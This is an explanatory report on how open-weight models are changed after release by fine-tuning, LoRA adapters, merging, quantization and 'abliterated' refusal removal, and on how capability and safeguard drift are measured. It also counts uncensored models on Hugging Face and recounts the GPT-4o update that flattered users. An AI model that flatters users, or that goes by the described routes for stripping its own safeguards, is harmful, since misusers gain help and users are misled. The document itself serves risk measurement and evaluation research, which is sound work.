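# How Community Modifications Change Open-Weight AI Models, and What Monitoring Can Detect

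## What can people change in an open-weight model after its release?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. The weights are the numbers in a neural network that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts them repeatedly using examples, and the result is a large file. In late October 2026, the French company Mistral put a model with a trillion weights on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). Three weeks of extra training had raised its scores in coding and cyber defence. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can now train the model further, for whatever purpose they choose.

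Open-weight is a looser term than open source. *The State of Open Source AI* (Mozilla, 2026) reviewed sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the full recipe for its training data. Outsiders can therefore rarely rebuild such a model from scratch, so they modify the finished weights instead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives ordinary reasons for doing so, such as adapting models to minority languages, legal drafting and medical notes, and keeping sensitive data on one's own machines. The models are also good enough to be worth modifying. Mozilla estimates that the best open models are about four months behind the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights and sell access.

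### The pretrained base and the original release

Developers build a language model in stages. In the long and expensive first stage, pretraining, the network learns patterns from an enormous amount of text. This produces the pretrained base, a model that continues text plausibly but has not been trained to follow or refuse instructions.

Post-training comes next. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does it. OpenAI first trains the pretrained base model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. Then it runs reinforcement learning, in which the model responds to prompts, reward signals rate the responses, and training makes responses like the higher-rated ones more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the response. Models learn to refuse harmful requests mostly during post-training,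 which is short and cheap compared with pretraining.

The original release means the weights as the developer published them. Usually that is the post-trained model, though some developers also publish the pretrained base. Confusing the two makes any comparison with a modified model misleading. If someone fine-tunes the post-trained model on cooking recipes and the result answers harmful requests, the fine-tuning has removed a safeguard. The same result from a pretrained base would not show a lost safeguard, because nobody had trained one into it.

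Labels on the hub don't help much here. Uploaders can fill in a field called "base_model", which, according to Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation, holds whichever model the new one came from. That model may itself be a fine-tune, as in the documentation's example, the chat model Zephyr 7B Beta. A company may also build its original release on another company's model. Microsoft built the smaller version of its speech model VibeVoice on Qwen2.5, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

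### Changes to the weights

A derivative is any model that someone makes by altering or combining published weights, and its lineage is the record of which models it came from. The most direct way to make one is full fine-tuning, which continues training on new data and can change every weight. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) writes the result as Φ₀ + ΔΦ, where Φ₀ is the starting set of weights and ΔΦ is the list of changes, one for each weight. Training looks for the ΔΦ that makes the target answers in the new dataset most probable, given their prompts. This objective has no term for keeping the old behaviour, so skills and refusals that the new data doesn't cover may survive or erode, and the person doing the training might not check.

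Full fine-tuning is also bulky, since each result is as large as its parent. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, Hu and colleagues put one copy at 350 gigabytes and a hundred customised copies at 35 terabytes. Their alternative, the low-rank adapter (LoRA), freezes the original weights and learns only a compact correction. Weights sit in rectangular grids, or matrices. For a matrix W, the adapted version is

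W′ = W + BA

where B and A are two much thinner matrices. If W has d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k, and r, the rank, is a small number that the person training picks in advance. The adapter then has r × (d + k) numbers to train where the full matrix has d × k, a count that also appears in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023). Take a 4096 by 4096 matrix at rank 16. The adapter trains 16 × 8,192 = 131,072 numbers, and full fine-tuning would train about 16.8 million, which is 128 times as many.

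B starts as all zeros, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like its parent. During training, the product BA can shift W along at most r independent directions. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a model to a task needs few directions, and they found that a rank of one or two could be enough on GPT-3. One of their GPT-3 adapters took up 35 megabytes, a ten-thousandth of the full model's size. Training needed 350 gigabytes of memory, compared with 1.2 terabytes for full fine-tuning.

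People can share an adapter in two forms. They can upload the small adapter file alone, which works only with its parent model. Or they can add the adapter to the parent's weights once (W + BA) and upload the result, a full-size model that runs like any other. Someone who downloads this merged model can't tell from its size that an adapter was used.

Merging needs no further training at all. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, subtracted a pretrained model's weights from those of a fine-tuned version, number by number, and treated the difference as a portable record of what the fine-tuning had done. Differences from several fine-tunes can go back onto the shared starting point together:

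θ_merged = θ₀ + Σ λᵢ (θᵢ − θ₀)

Here θ₀ is the common ancestor, each θᵢ is one of its fine-tunes, and λᵢ sets how strongly that fine-tune counts. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) gives this version, with a separate λ for each model. With one fine-tune and λ = 1, the formula returns that fine-tune. With two, each at one half, it gives the average of their weights. The subtraction only works if the models share an architecture.

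Merging matters on a public hub because people can use it to combine their own models with ones that others have uploaded. Ilharco and colleagues searched Hugging Face for checkpoints compatible with T5, a small language model from Google, and found 427. For each checkpoint, they tried adding the difference between its weights and the original T5's to their own fine-tuned models, and they kept whichever did best on held-out data. The average score over four language tasks rose from 78.1 to 78.6. The gain was small, but it required no access to anyone else's training data. A difference in weights can also be subtracted. The same team trained GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original model, and cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8% with little loss of fluency.

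Each difference depends on whether θ₀ is the pretrained base or the original release. If θ₀ is the pretrained base and the fine-tunes descend from a post-trained release, each difference includes the developer's instruction and safety training as well as the community's changes, and the λs rescale both. Someone combining a coding model with a storytelling model may therefore adjust the safety training without realizing it.

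Quantization rounds a model's weights so that each takes fewer bits to store. Developers often publish weights at 16 bits each, and quantized copies commonly use 8 or 4. A trillion-parameter model takes up about 2 terabytes at 16 bits and roughly 500 gigabytes at 4. AEmotion Studio, the software maker behind the *VibeVoice* collection, reports running a 17.6-gigabyte speech model in about 8 gigabytes of memory. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* encourages developers to upload quantized versions for people with limited computing power and to document how performance differs. People quantize models to save memory rather than to change their behaviour, but the rounding slightly alters nearly every weight.

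*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) lists quantization, merging, pruning and distillation among the changes that researchers have found can weaken a model's safety. Pruning deletes some of the model's weights. Distillation trains a new "student" model to imitate an existing model's outputs. The student need not contain any of the existing model's weights, so it is a borderline case of a "derivative."

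Some people alter a model to remove its trained refusals. Uploaders call these models "uncensored", or "abliterated" for one particular kind, and Casper and colleagues say there are thousands of them among text models. This category is based on purpose, so it overlaps with the others. For example, an uncensored model may be a fine-tune, and somebody else may then merge or quantize it.

### Changes around the weights

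A scaffold is software that surrounds a model without changing its weights, so comparing two copies of the weights will never reveal one. A scaffold might give the model a calculator, web search, a memory of earlier work, a plan to follow or several attempts at the same problem. OpenAI designed gpt-oss, the pair of open-weight models it released in August 2025, to work with scaffolds, and trained both models to use web search and run Python code.

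Scaffolds make it easier to see the difference between what a model can do and what it is willing to do. Capability is the set of tasks a model can perform, and how well, under given conditions. Willingness is shorthand for how often it complies with requests, and is not a claim about intentions. The two are easy to confuse in testing because a model that refuses every question on a chemistry exam scores zero, no matter how well it could have answered.

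Fine-tuning can change both a model's abilities and how readily it complies with requests. Training on medical notes may make a model better at medicine, and several studies cited by Casper and colleagues found that even harmless training data can make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Removing refusals targets compliance, but it can also raise test scores if refusals had been marked as wrong answers.

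A scaffold mainly changes a model's capability. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment by O'Brien and others with a model whose developers had filtered information about biological threats out of its training data. The model could still answer questions on the subject when the researchers gave it a text containing the answer, and a search tool might supply such a text too. A scaffold's standing instructions can also make a model refuse more or less often.

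Capability drift is the change in what a derivative or scaffolded system can do, compared with the original release. Safeguard drift is the change in how often a derivative complies with harmful requests. A model can change a lot on either measure while barely changing on the other.

### What the developer gives up

A company that keeps its model's weights private can see and log every request, because requests pass through its servers. It can also filter the model's inputs and outputs, suspend accounts, and quickly replace the model.

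OpenAI used several of these powers in April 2025. It began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday the 24th and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's tests before launch had mostly looked good, as had a trial with a small share of users. A few expert testers felt something was slightly off, but the company launched the update anyway. It watched usage and user feedback over the weekend, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday night, and on Monday started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

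Developers mostly lose the ability to add protections or revoke access once they release a model's weights. OpenAI acknowledges in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that attackers could retrain the models for harm after release and that it could not then do either. Anyone who builds on the models has to recreate the protections that OpenAI runs around its own products. A developer can publish a filter along with the weights, but the UK AI Security Institute notes in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that users can trivially switch it off. A company that hosts an open model for customers can keep logs and run its own filters, but the original developer doesn't automatically see them.

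Microsoft has tried to withdraw open models at least twice. In April 2024 its researchers published WizardLM 2, then deleted it within hours because they had skipped a required toxicity test. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it elsewhere.

The other case was VibeVoice, a text-to-speech system that Microsoft released on 25 August 2025. According to the project page, Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), the company removed the speech-generation code on 5 September after finding people using it in ways it had not intended. AEmotion Studio's page says that Microsoft took down the weights of the larger version the same day, and that somebody had saved a copy the day before. The studio still offers that copy, with the missing code restored from a community version. Its page also lists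 Microsoft's logging of requests among the protections it says are built into the weights. That can't be right, because a weights file on someone else's computer does not send request logs to Microsoft.

Bengio and colleagues think taking a model down still puts a significant barrier in front of casual misusers, though not determined ones. Developers can also publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. For the same reason, a bad update like GPT-4o's wouldn't reach everyone automatically. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites irreversible spread across borders as one reason to treat misuse of open-weight models as a shared international problem.

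Developers commonly report how often a new open-weight model refuses unsafe prompts. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (OpenAI, 2025) identifies "one key flaw" in such tests, which is that they examine the version the developer released. People often run a different version. On Hugging Face's *Models* page in late October 2026, a recent release from the Chinese developer DeepSeek showed 117,000 downloads, while a quantized copy from another group showed 1.38 million and an abliterated copy 27,000. Downloads are a rough guide to use, since a hosting company can download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers. Even so, most of the downloads across those three entries were of files that DeepSeek had not published. The usefulness of testing the original release therefore depends on how well the results apply to the modified versions people use.

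## How is drift from the original release measured?

To find out whether test results for an original release still hold for a modified version, an evaluator runs the same test on both and subtracts:

capability drift = derivative's score − original release's score

Evaluators have to give the original and modified models the same questions, prompts, tools and token budget, which is the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) a model may write per question. If the original answers 60% of the questions correctly and a fine-tune answers 57%, capability drift on that test is −3 percentage points. Drift may differ on another test, since a fine-tune can get better at medicine and worse at arithmetic. When the modification is a scaffold, the evaluator changes the tools but keeps everything else the same, including the weights.

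Safeguard drift works the same way, with compliance rates on harmful requests:

safeguard drift = derivative's compliance rate − original release's compliance rate

If the original model complies with 5% of a list of harmful requests and a derivative complies with 40%, safeguard drift is +35 percentage points. The main difficulty is ensuring that both models were tested the same way and that the difference isn't due to chance.

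### How format can fake a change

A model's score depends partly on the software used to test it. One program wraps each question in a chat template, which is fixed text and markers that mark where the user's message begins and ends. Another program, the answer extractor, searches the model's reply for its final answer. Fine-tuning often changes where in the reply a model puts that answer, so a derivative can gain or lose points at the extraction step even if its knowledge hasn't changed.

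In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) measured the size of this effect by comparing pretrained base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, mostly on maths problems. On 500 school science questions, an extractor that read only answers inside a typeset box reported a gain of 30.6 points for one pair. An extractor that also accepted answers stated in an ordinary sentence reported a gain of 9.8 points from the same outputs. The first extractor had given the base model no credit for answers like "The correct answer is B". Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice tests, 82% of the reported gain came from answer formatting. That share may not apply to fine-tunes of post-trained releases, which have already learned to follow format instructions. In a 32-billion-parameter pair with a different training recipe, almost none of the gain came from formatting.

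Answer format can even reverse the sign of the measured drift. *EvE* (2026), a paper on a training algorithm, includes a test on 1,319 grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark. The untouched model scored 27.9% when the scorer required a particular answer line and 73.5% when it was flexible. The fine-tunes used the required line, so their two scores were nearly the same. Strict scoring therefore favoured them, although every one had scored below the untouched model on an initial sample of 100 questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a scorer that took the last option mentioned in a reply as the answer. This penalised models that answered first and then explained why the other options were wrong, and it produced a false gain of 29.8 points for a fine-tune.

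Models compared under equal token budgets also need enough tokens to finish their answers. Gan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning*, tested a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K before and after fine-tuning. With a limit of 192 tokens, the score rose from 1.0% to 14.0%, but with 768 tokens, it fell from 24.0% to 14.5%. The fine-tuned model had learned to answer briefly, while the shorter limit kept cutting off the unmodified model before it had worked through the problem. Gan and colleagues also found real gains that most tests would miss. Training on one language task raised accuracy by 41 to 46 points in the answer format used for training, but by almost nothing in three other formats.

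The chat template used in testing can also affect how much of a model's safeguards appear to have been lost. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) reports an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 chat model on GSM8K under five templates, then tested it under each of them. In many cases, testing with a different template than the one used in fine-tuning reduced the loss of safety, with no change to the weights.

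A single template setting can change the results substantially. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tested the same 9-billion-parameter Qwen model as Gan and colleagues. The model can reason in writing before it answers, and the setting switches this on or off. One set of questions checked whether the model would decline chances to gain more resources or access than its task needed. The unmodified model declined 95.6% of the time with reasoning on and 82.8% with it off. An evaluator who left reasoning on for the original and off for an exact copy would record a 13-point fall.

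The reasoning setting can also hide a real change. Kaplan fine-tuned the model on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, and compared the result with a copy trained only on correct advice. The difference was −1.2 points with reasoning on, too small to distinguish from noise, and −30.4 with it off. He used the copy as his reference to separate the effect of harmful advice from that of fine-tuning in general. That is a sensible design for finding causes, but measuring drift requires a comparison with the original release.

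### Compliance and competence

Safeguard tests usually rely on another model to judge the replies, and the judge can mislabel incompetent replies as harmful. The clearest evidence comes from Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They fine-tuned four post-trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. They trained each model on five harmless datasets with four adapter settings. Each run lasted five epochs, or passes through the data, and they saved a checkpoint after each epoch, for a total of 400.

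Four of the datasets had answers that a program could check, so the team could measure how well each model had learned its task. They then gave the models 1,840 harmful requests from existing safety benchmarks and used Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier for unsafe content, to judge the replies. The table gives some results for ordinary adapter training, in percent. Each "after" figure comes from the checkpoint, out of 20, that was most accurate on the training task.

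| Model | Training task | Task accuracy, before → after | Replies judged harmful, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | GSM8K (maths) | 45.9 → 68.5 | 5.1 → 6.9 |
| Llama 1B | BoolQ (true or false) | 42.1 → 87.3 | 9.4 → 17.1 |
| Qwen 4B | GSM8K (maths) | 57.7 → 72.8 | 27.0 → 8.5 |
| Qwen 4B | ARC (one-letter science answers) | 78.2 → 86.9 | 27.0 → 48.7 |
| Qwen 8B | ARC (one-letter science answers) | 86.4 → 91.0 | 6.8 → 35.8 |

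The last column overstates how much training on science questions damaged Qwen 8B's safeguards. Models trained on one-letter or one-word answers often gave them to every question, including the safety questions. One Llama 8B fine-tune responded to a request for help destroying evidence of a murder with the word "FALSE". Llama Guard labelled many such replies unsafe, even though they gave no help with a crime. The team also measured perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is to another language model, and found that checkpoints with more garbled replies tended to get worse safety ratings. They recommend reporting perplexity next to any safety score.

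Even when the replies are coherent, the size and direction of the drift depend on the test and the judge. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, Llama 8B had a much lower harmfulness rate than the original on the SORRY-Bench benchmark, but a higher one on a set of 500 requests chosen for their clearly harmful intent. SORRY-Bench's own judge checks whether a reply fulfils the request. Its compliance rates were generally higher than Llama Guard's harmfulness rates, because a model can respond to a bad request with something harmless. For Llama 1B, the two rates often moved in opposite directions during training.

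Responses with the same compliance label can differ widely in toxicity, as an example from *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) shows. A user asked two fine-tuned models for insults to use on a relative. One produced a vague sentence about the economy, and the other produced a list of abuse. The SORRY-Bench judge marked both as compliance. A Google tool that estimates how likely readers are to find a text toxic scored the first response 0.04 and the second 0.90.

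A model helps someone do harm only if it answers the request and the answer works. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that an original release complies with 10% of dangerous requests and 80% of those answers would help. It gives usable help on 8% of dangerous requests. A badly made derivative complies with 90%, but only 5% of those answers would help, so it gives usable help on 4.5%. Its safeguard drift is +80 points, but it is less useful to a criminal than the original. The opposite case is more worrying. A fine-tune that gets better at chemistry and refuses as often as before could give more usable help, but its safeguard drift is zero.

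Evaluators should therefore report compliance and competence together for the same checkpoint, including when they judge fixes. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA, a version of adapter training meant to preserve refusals. The safest SafeLoRA checkpoint of Llama 8B on GSM8K cut harmful replies to 2.5%, but its maths accuracy was 49.7%, only about four points higher than the model's accuracy before fine-tuning.

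### How far results move between runs

Fraser and colleagues wanted to study why fine-tuning weakens safeguards, but found they first had to check whether the measurements were repeatable. They fine-tuned two models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, on two general question-and-answer datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, using 14,624 examples from each. They ran every combination five times with different random seeds, which determine things like the order of the training examples. They also trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions. Altogether they saved 150 checkpoints and tested each one on SORRY-Bench's 440 harmful requests. Training Llama on its own answers raised compliance far less than training it on the original answers did.

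In the most extreme case, Llama trained for four epochs on Dolly complied with 73% or 82% of the requests depending on the seed, a difference of about 40 requests between models made from the same data with the same recipe. Testing a single checkpoint five times also gave different results, and the spread was generally wider for fine-tunes than for the starting models. One Llama fine-tune scolded the user for a racist request once and wrote the abuse another time. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choices more random, increased Llama's average compliance but had no clear effect on Mistral's.

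Fraser and colleagues describe both starting models as instruction-tuned, but their links lead to the pretrained versions. If they used those versions, the rise in compliance over the starting models doesn't measure lost safeguards, though the variation between runs is still informative.

An evaluator can estimate this noise with what Kaplan calls a null test, which compares two sets of answers from the same unmodified model. The true drift is zero, so any measured difference is noise. Kaplan also reports the smallest drift that his test would detect 80% of the time. This threshold is 2.8 times the standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in a measured difference. For his set of 35 harmful requests, the threshold was 11 to 23 points, and halving it would take about four times as many questions.

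Small capability tests are also unreliable. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested public fine-tunes on competition maths. One test, the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. Changing the seed moved scores by up to 15 points, and changing the hardware moved them by up to 8. OpenRS, one family of fine-tunes, had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no statistically significant gain when they repeated the tests over several seeds.

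An easy way to measure drift more precisely is to give both models the same questions and analyse the difference on each one. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this where feasible. Models tend to get the same questions wrong, so taking the difference cancels much of the error. If two models' results have a correlation of 0.5, pairing them halves the variance of the measured drift.

### The average, the most used and the most capable derivative

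Drift across a popular model's many derivatives can be measured in three ways. The average drift shows what a typical modification does. The drift of the most used derivative shows what most people are running, which may be a plain quantized copy, like the DeepSeek copy with about twelve times the downloads of the original entry. The drift of the most capable derivative, which is hard to estimate from the average, matters most for misuse because a determined person can pick that derivative and ignore the rest.

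Some invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose people make 1,000 fine-tunes of a model, and their true drifts on a test follow a bell curve with a mean of −1 point and a standard deviation of 3. The expected drift of the best one is

E[best] = μ + σ × m

where μ is the mean, σ is the standard deviation, and m is the expected maximum of 1,000 independent draws from a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1). To get a rough value for m, let Φ(z) be the chance that one draw falls below z. All 1,000 fall below z with probability Φ(z)¹⁰⁰⁰. That probability is one half when Φ(z) = 0.99931, which gives z ≈ 3.20. This is the median of the best draw. Its mean is slightly higher, about 3.24, because the best draw occasionally lands a long way out. So the best fine-tune gains −1 + 3 × 3.24 ≈ 8.7 points, even though the typical one got worse.

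An evaluator doesn't see true drifts, though, only scores with noise in them. On a test with n questions, a model that gets a share p of them right has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.6 × 0.4/500) ≈ 0.022

or about 2.2 points, for a 500-question test with 60% correct. Now imagine 1,000 identical copies of the original, each tested on its own random set of 500 questions. Nobody has improved anything, but the best copy will score about 3.24 × 2.2 ≈ 7 points above 60%. Someone who publishes only that score has discovered a seven-point improvement that doesn't exist.

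Seven points is close to a worst case. Normally all the models answer the same 500 questions, so an easy set raises every score. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this shared noise from the randomness in each model's answers. Only that randomness can make one identical copy outscore another, so copies that always gave the same answers would tie. If it made up half of the variance, the highest-scoring copy would score about 5 points above the average.

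In practice, observed drift combines real differences with noise. If the test adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 2.2 to the scores of the same 1,000 fine-tunes, and the original's score is known exactly, the observed drifts have a standard deviation of √(3² + 2.2²) ≈ 3.7. The top scorer then appears to have gained −1 + 3.24 × 3.7 ≈ 11 points. Only about 65% of the variance (9 out of 13.8) reflects real differences. On average, the same share of the top scorer's 12-point lead over the mean is real, so its true drift is about +6.9 and its score overstates the gain by roughly four points. The fine-tune that improved most has a true drift of 8.7, so the top scorer is often a different fine-tune.

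Testing the top scorer again on fresh questions corrects this error. Its lucky guesses don't carry over, so the new score will on average show the true gain of 6.9. The evaluator should report only the new score, because averaging it with the old one would bring back some of the luck. Retesting the top 20 gives a better chance of finding the truly best model. But choosing a winner from the retest creates a smaller version of the same error, so the final figure needs a third set of questions.

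Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, did something similar with real leaderboards, ranking models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescoring them on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the first-placed model's score was off by 2.38 points on average. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks with results from 173 systems, they estimate that the joint leaders' 79.2% is 0.9 points too high. That is much less than seven points, partly because the systems differ in ability, so only a few are close enough to place first, and partly because all are tested on the same tasks. The error still matters for claims of progress, because seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points.

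Kaplan picked out the behaviours that had changed most in a preliminary round of behavioural testing, then wrote new questions about them. On one behaviour, an apparent drop of about 18 points shrank to 12. The first estimate was very uncertain, so the two results are compatible, but changes selected for being large usually look smaller when they are tested again.

Readers often can't tell how many attempts preceded a published score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how developers could test several private variants on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, and publish only the best. Someone who tries fifty merges and uploads only the best does the same on a smaller scale. The accuracies in the table above are also the best of 20 checkpoints. For Qwen 4B on ARC, with 389 test questions, luck from picking the best checkpoint would explain at most about 3 points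 of the 8.7-point gain, so most of the gain is probably real.

### Training on the test questions

Fresh questions also help with test contamination, where a model has trained on the test questions or close copies of them. Many benchmarks are published with their answers, so a fine-tuner can include them in a training dataset by accident, or on purpose to raise the model's leaderboard rank. Repeating the test doesn't expose this, because a model that has memorised the answers will get the same high score every time.

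A held-out test uses questions that the model can't have trained on, for example because nobody had published them yet. The new questions may be harder, so the evaluator should compare drifts rather than raw scores:

gap = drift on the public test − drift on the held-out test

A much larger gain on older questions than on newer ones suggests that the improvement is specific to the older questions. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested models on both the 2024 AIME and the 2025 AIME. LIMR, a fine-tune of the pretrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 10.0 points above its parent on the 2024 exam but 0.9 points below it on the 2025 exam. Oat-Zero, another fine-tune of the same model, gained 7.3 points on the 2024 exam and 0.1 on the 2025 exam. OpenThinker, a fine-tune of a different Qwen model, gained 18.2 points in 2024 and 18.7 in 2025, so its improvement looks genuine.

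This is evidence of overfitting, meaning that a model has become better at particular questions than at the skill they are supposed to test. It doesn't prove that anyone trained on the 2024 questions, because a team that compares many training runs on the 2024 exam and keeps the best will also get a gain that shrinks on new questions. With 30 questions per exam, some of the gap could also be noise. A held-out test can show that a gain doesn't generalise, but finding out why usually requires the training data.

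Contamination of the original release distorts measured drift in the other direction. If the original memorised some of the public answers, its score is too high, and a fine-tune that has forgotten them will seem to have lost more ability than a held-out test would show. But questions are held out only until they enter training data, and anyone fine-tuning a model today can include the 2025 exam.

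## How many modified models exist, and how do they spread?

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face in late November 2026. A repository is a page with its own set of files. One repository can hold several versions of a model, and dozens can hold copies of the same one, so the number of repositories isn't the number of distinct models. The hub is growing quickly. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses data on 1.86 million models collected in mid-2025, 57% of the later total.

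Nobody knows how many of these models are derivatives, because Hugging Face relies on uploaders to name the parent. Laufer and colleagues used those declarations to draw family trees. The tree for Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, has 147 members. IBM's model has 18 direct children: five fine-tunes and 13 quantized copies. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, have children of their own. In general, people rarely build on quantized copies. The Granite tree goes down five generations, and a few trees on the hub reach nearly 40. Many trees are shallow, though, with most members descending directly from one popular model.

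Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of parent and child models across 320,065 links and found that they differed in 15% of cases, or about 48,000. When they differed, the child's licence was usually less restrictive. Google's licence for its Gemma models, for example, forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement. When the licence of a Gemma derivative changes, the new one is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such terms. Some of these uploads probably breach Google's licence, and someone who reads only the derivative's page wouldn't know that any restrictions applied.

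Documentation also usually gets thinner as a model is modified further. A child's model card, the page that describes the model, is on average about half as long as its parent's. About 30% of derivatives have cards containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". All of these findings cover only declared relationships. If an uploader leaves the parent blank, the model looks unrelated to any other.

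### What people download

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analyzes Hugging Face's internal download logs from June 2020 to August 2025, counting at most one download of a model per user per day. Annotators examined 2,875 of the most downloaded models, which made up about half of all downloads, and recorded how each was made. Fine-tunes accounted for 21% of the downloads, models with continued pretraining for 16%, and quantized copies for 4%. Models modified two or more times accounted for 7%.

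On their own, these shares are a poor guide to community activity. A chat model counts as derived even if the same developer made the pretrained base, so some of the 21% is developers' ordinary post-training of their own models. The sample also includes image models and old text classifiers, and some of the downloads are automatic. For example, one widely used program for running models downloads a small 2022 model from Meta whenever its developers' tests run.

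Quantized models rose from 3.8% of downloads in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025, while merges fell from 3.8% in 2023 to 1.3%. Three groups that mostly convert other people's models into more convenient formats received over 22% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. Longpre and colleagues call such groups intermediaries. They decide which models are easy to run on a home computer, and they are just as important for uncensored models.

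### Four counts of uncensored models

Estimates of the number of uncensored models on Hugging Face range from 6,500 to over 12,000. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found 11,598, and *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608 two months later. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, found 12,360 repositories. Most recently, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article for the news site Transformer, reported more than 6,500 models with one of three labels.

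| Count | Data up to | Search | What it counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 1 July 2025 | 15 terms such as "uncensored" and "NSFW", 41 names of mainstream models, two smaller lists | Language models that a classifier labelled uncensored | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | 9 September 2025 | 18 terms, including "roleplay" | Text-generating models that matched a term | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | Early March 2026 | 55 terms, plus every upload from 15 prolific accounts | Repositories from January 2024 onwards that GPT-5 linked to safeguard removal | 12,360 |
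| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | "Abliterated", "uncensored" and "heretic" | Models with one of these tags | Over 6,500 |

Most entries in the two largest counts are compressed versions of other models. Lin and colleagues classed 8,647 of their models this way, nearly all of them quantized. 10a Labs classed 8,164 repositories this way, and another 178 were datasets. Excluding these leaves about 2,950 models in the first count and about 4,000 in the second, which covers eight more months of uploads.

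These smaller numbers are reasonably consistent. 10a Labs found an average of about 89 new originals a month before November 2025, which would make roughly 1,600 between January 2024 and the end of June 2025. Lin and colleagues found 2,168 models made by training or abliteration by the end of June 2025, but their count includes models from 2022 and 2023.

Lin and colleagues also used a broader definition, counting any model without proper safeguards as uncensored, whether or not somebody had removed them. Their most downloaded entry is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a pretrained base model that was never trained to refuse. They give an average of 15,461 downloads per model, or about 179 million in total. Seven models that Mistral and the research group EleutherAI published themselves account for 73 million of those, and none of the seven is a derivative with its refusals removed. Sokhansanj's total was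 only 43 million downloads, with figures missing for about a tenth of the models. At the time, one ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38 million.

Sokhansanj's method has a different weakness because it relies on keywords. A search for "roleplay" will pick up models that write fiction but still refuse dangerous requests. Keyword searches will also miss models with uninformative descriptions. Lin and colleagues give the example of ToxicHermes, whose page doesn't mention safeguards but lists a training dataset known to contain harmful material.

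Lin and colleagues searched for such models by linking 17,104 language models to their declared parents and training datasets. They labelled some of the models and datasets by hand, then trained a neural network to label the rest from their descriptions and the models and datasets linked to them. On models with known labels, the network was right 99% of the time, compared with 74% for keyword matching. The 99% probably overstates the network's accuracy, because the known cases were fairly easy. Half were models that a directory or their own page called uncensored, and the other half came from organisations that described their safety training.

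10a Labs used GPT-5 to sort 17,727 search results and threw out 30% as irrelevant. It ran the classifier once and didn't check the labels against human judgement, so the classifier's error rate is unknown. Lin and colleagues queried about a hundred models to see if they complied, and Sokhansanj queried 20 modified ones. Apart from those queries, all four totals depend on what people wrote about their models.

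The 6,500 figure is the latest but also one of the lowest, probably because it relies on three labels. In early 2026, 10a Labs found roughly 900 to 1,100 relevant uploads a month. At that pace, its total would have passed 15,000 by July. The three labels would then cover less than half of the repositories that a wider search finds, unless many of those repositories had since disappeared.

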